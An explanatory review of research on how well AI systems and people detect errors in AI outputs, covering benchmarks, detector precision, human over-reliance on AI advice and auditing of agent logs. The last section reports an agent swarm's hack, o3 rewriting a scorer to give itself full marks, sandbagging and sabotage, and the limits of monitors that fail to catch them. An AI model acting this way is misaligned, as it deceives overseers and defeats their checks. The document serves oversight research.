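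Newer models that reason before answering may repeat their errors even more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the larger model on a set of competition maths problems, the probability was 0.49 with reasoning and 0.30 without. This harmed majority voting only slightly overall, because the models also made fewer errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with reasoning on.

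Another option is to change how many verdicts it takes to flag a response. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports a test with nine verdicts per response and three rules, under which a model tried to correct its answer if any, most or all of the verdicts indicated an error. Requiring more verdicts reduced false alarms but missed more errors, and under every rule the model spoiled more answers than it fixed.

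### Whether a justification helps the reader

Even with a better detector, a person would still have to decide whether to believe its explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied the closely related question of whether a model's justification for its own answer helps a reader tell if the answer is right.

Nineteen university students judged answers to competition maths problems, drawn from a pool of 40, half of them wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight different ones with it, and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each condition had at most 152 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments, which is too small to show that justifications do harm. But there is no sign that they helped, even though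 the students could read the full working.

For a larger test, the researchers used three small commercial LLMs as raters instead of people. The LLMs' agreement with the students was moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was correct and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the justification. They then calculated the share of answers in each group that the rater judged correctly with the justification, and averaged the four shares to get a score. As with balanced accuracy, a rater that accepts everything scores 50%.

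They applied this to seven models on five benchmarks and found that the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters accepted their wrong answers. On grade-school maths, DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of questions correctly but scored 57%, while OLMo2 7B answered 75.4% correctly and scored 76%.

There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. DeepSeek-V3 got only about eight of the 200 questions wrong, and those were probably harder to judge than OLMo2's many errors. The raters could also reason before judging an answer without its justification, but had to respond immediately when they saw the justification. Some of their mistakes may come from having less chance to think rather than from persuasive text.

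Zhu and colleagues also tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in a more formal style or in simpler language did not help consistently, and all three lowered the scores on grade-school maths. Making justifications sound less certain where the model's confidence was low worked no better than making them all sound uncertain.

Two methods did help, and both add information that the original justification lacks. For maths, a model compared the response with alternative responses to the same question and rewrote the justification to point out where they differed, which raised scores by 2 to 8 points. This didn't work reliably for factual questions. For those, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check each claim, and they inserted its objections into the text. This raised scores by 3 to 9 points. Comparing alternatives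 probably does little against self-consistent errors, because the alternatives would contain the same mistake. Fact-checking can catch those errors, but only if the checker has the right information. For example, a checker that also placed the Grieg crater on Mars would have left that claim unmarked.

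## What error detection means for people overseeing AI

In AI-assisted oversight, people supervise AI systems with the help of other AI systems that point out problems. Missed errors are a concern because people can't check everything AI systems produce and use a detector to decide what to read. If they read only what it flags, they never see the errors it misses. Those errors end up in the finished work, and if developers train a model on people's verdicts, the training rewards the model for making such errors.

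*DeepFact* (2026), a study of the long reports that AI systems write after searching many sources, notes that verifying one claim in such a report can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds of claims. The University of Washington's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that experts working without AI were only 60.8% accurate on claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

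ReaLMistake supports one step of this argument, that detectors miss errors. In early 2024, the strongest models missed most of the errors in GPT-4's responses on two of three tasks. The benchmark can't show whether people have time to check everything, because Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks that a person can check in a few minutes. They also didn't test people working with a detector, so it is unclear which errors a person would have caught with its help.

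The responses in ReaLMistake weren't meant to deceive anyone. A model that hides errors on purpose might be harder to catch, and the benchmark doesn't measure how much harder.

People may see some of the errors a detector misses if they also read a random sample of the responses it passed. If they read 300 of these and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed responses are faulty. But this only works if the readers can recognise errors, and the experts' 60.8% makes that doubtful for difficult claims.

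### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

About 62% of GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake are faulty. In most real uses the share is probably much lower, and this changes what a flag means. If a share *x* of the responses is faulty, then

precision = recall × *x* / (recall × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*))

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical detector with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, far better than any model in the 2024 tests. Only the error rate changes from row to row.

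| Faulty responses | Faulty ones flagged, per 10,000 responses | Correct ones flagged, per 10,000 responses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 6,076 | 190 | 97% |
| 10% | 980 | 450 | 69% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

When 1% of responses are faulty, a detector that flags 98% of faulty responses and 5% of correct ones is right in only about one flag in six. There are 99 correct responses for every faulty one, so the detector raises about five false flags for each fault it catches. The share of flags that are right falls as faults become rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

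The precision figures from ReaLMistake would fall in the same way. GPT-4-0125 had a precision of 88.9% and a recall of 59.5% on GPT-4's MathGen responses. Together with the error rate, these figures imply that it flagged about 12% of the correct responses. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same but only 1% of responses were faulty, its precision would be about 5%. This is a rough estimate, since the false-alarm rate comes from 53 correct responses, and errors in ordinary use may be easier or harder to find than those in the benchmark.

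A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the 1% row, someone who reads only the flagged responses reads 593 instead of 10,000 and still sees 98 of the 100 faulty ones. But five out of six flags are false alarms, and a reader who has dismissed many of them may start to dismiss real errors too. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise precision in this case from 17% to 66%, whereas raising recall from 98% to 100% would barely change it.

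*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI auditors for code and scientific results, points out that a detector's recall is little help in predicting how it will do elsewhere unless people also know its false-alarm rate. Some apparent false alarms in the study were real defects that the researchers had accidentally introduced while building supposedly clean cases. For example, one report claimed a run that no file had performed. Measured false-alarm rates can therefore be too high, particularly when the detector is more careful than the people who made the test.

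### Detection by newer models

The scores in Kamoi and colleagues' paper are from early 2024, so evidence on newer models must come from other tests. One of them, *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026), resembles AnsCls, the task with the unanswerable questions. Chen, Wu and Chang planted faulty premises in its requests for recommendations. In one example, a user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the information given to the model doesn't include font sizes. GPT-5.5 detected the problem in 59.6% of cases, and the best of the eleven models in 60.0%. When GPT-5.5 detected the problem, it usually identified the cause correctly.

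These models were not asked to look for errors, whereas the detectors in ReaLMistake were. The result is therefore better evidence of whether models volunteer an objection than of whether they could find the problem if asked.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests detection more directly. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. As in ReaLMistake, the errors are natural. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. The table gives the results in percent for five of the 29 models tested as detectors.

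| Detector | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6 | 11.9 |
| o3 | 62.3 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1 | 1.8 |

The weaker models accepted almost every step, right or wrong. GPT-4.1's recall is close to what GPT-4-0125 had on two of ReaLMistake's tasks, but here the models better at mathematics also caught more errors. This is evidence against a general rule that stronger models have lower recall.

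GPT-5's 78.7% may somewhat overstate how well it detects errors. Any step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, so a detector that finds one error can easily get credit for several. The percentages imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error, and that GPT-5 flagged 148 of these but correctly identified the first wrong step in only 107. It also flagged six of the 42 correct solutions. A reader who went straight to the first step GPT-5 flagged would therefore often be looking in the wrong place.

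GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems. That is unfortunate, because people most need help checking the work of the strongest models. Longer reasoning helped the detectors, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, made little difference. Voting had also done little for most detectors on ReaLMistake.

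The most striking progress is on CRED, a benchmark of errors in research that evaluates government policies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built it after generating 1,000 such papers with AI, far more than they could afford to have people review. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. Some eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found about 83%, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reached 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

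The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and recall falls when a paper has several. The researchers seem to have planted the errors, because they could sort papers into sets with one error and with two, and it is rare to know exactly how many mistakes a natural paper contains. They measured precision with an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model that reached 99%. They also found that the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to decide when a paper no longer needs a human reviewer.

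Another test shows why the missing figure matters. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes AI reviewers that check changes to scientific code. The researchers planted defects, such as a flipped sign or degrees confused with radians, and 47 of these reached the reviewers. Depending on the model, the reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 clean changes. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects (98%) but also rejected the most clean changes (58%).

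The researchers chose it anyway. That can make sense when another AI system does the rework and a false rejection does little harm. But a reviewer like this would save hardly any work for a person who has to read every flag. Codex 5.6 Sol might not raise as many false alarms on CRED, where the task and prompts are different, but a recall of 99% doesn't rule out that it does.

### Whether AI help improves people's checking

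A good detector is of little use to oversight if people make worse decisions with it. The early evidence was encouraging. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a model. But someone who notices more flaws won't necessarily judge the summary as a whole more accurately.

A later, much larger study had less encouraging results. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Sampura Research led the work, with co-authors from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute. The questions included whether a model was being deceptive, whether a plan for a robot was safe and whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as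 the group's.

Without help, the groups answered 62.5% of questions correctly, and Claude Sonnet alone answered 65.3% correctly. They often got different questions wrong. Always knowing which of the two to trust would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, so combining them could have helped a lot.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the first method and 64.5% with the second. But on the questions Claude Sonnet got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

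This doesn't show in the overall figure because people did better where the AI was right. With Claude Sonnet's help, they gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of questions that it answered correctly, which adds about 4.8 points to the total. They lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracts about 5.6. The gain and loss nearly cancel out for someone who only wants answers, but the result is bad for oversight, because a human check on an AI system is useful mainly where the system is wrong.

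There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers collected the conditions in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people to them at random, so the difference may partly reflect who took part. The AI counts as "wrong" based on the answer the model gave on its own, which was not always the advice people saw. The assistants also gave people answers to adopt. A critic that only points out problems might work differently, because it gives people a reason to doubt an answer instead.

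Still, over-reliance is a plausible explanation. When Claude Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people rarely picked the right one. On a set of questions about deceptive models, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they chose from the list. They couldn't see which answer the model ranked first, so the rationale for that answer may have been more persuasive. Shi and colleagues point to earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice.

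The people in these experiments can tell, at least sometimes, that the AI is wrong. Researchers also want to know what happens when the supervisor is much weaker than the system. One way to study this now is to have a model that is bad at finding errors judge a better model's long solutions, then compare its verdicts with the errors experts have marked. The weaker model stands in for the person, and the comparison shows whether a method such as critique or debate leads it to the right verdict. This approach needs detailed expert labels, which are expensive and still rare.

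### Auditing the logs of AI agents

People overseeing AI increasingly have to read records of what agents did, as well as check their answers. In 2026 the evaluation organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so METR had AI systems do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

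Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, quote METR's warnings about this. METR's staff thought their AI analysts may have made errors nobody caught. They also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the agent's own view of events without question when reviewing a transcript, much as the detectors in ReaLMistake accepted Mick Adams's false birthplace.

Hall and Thompson then tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR's reviewers had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on its task, and around 80% of sandbagging cases, in which it hides what it can do. Every auditor caught a case of reward hacking in which OpenAI's o3 changed the scoring function to give itself full marks and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer "will believe every submission is correct". An agent that didn't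 spell out its plan would presumably be harder to catch.

The sandbagging cases are closer to deception than anything in ReaLMistake, but they are mostly staged. Researchers typically told a model to sabotage a task and then removed the instruction from its written reasoning. Sabotage produced this way may leave different traces from sabotage that a model comes up with by itself.

If 1% of transcripts contained sandbagging, about one in seven flags from an auditor with these rates would be correct. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't good enough where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. The second claim seems too optimistic when the behaviour is rare. In 10,000 transcripts, the auditor would raise about 575 flags if 1% contained sandbagging and 500 if none did. With no sandbagging, a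 false-alarm rate of 5.75% instead of 5% would also produce 575 flags. To estimate rare misbehaviour this way, people would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely or read many of the flagged transcripts themselves.

Reading the transcripts can also catch what the auditor's report leaves out. In an Anthropic experiment with three sabotaging models, an automated auditor alone exposed only one. A person found the signs that exposed the other two by reading some of the transcripts that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.
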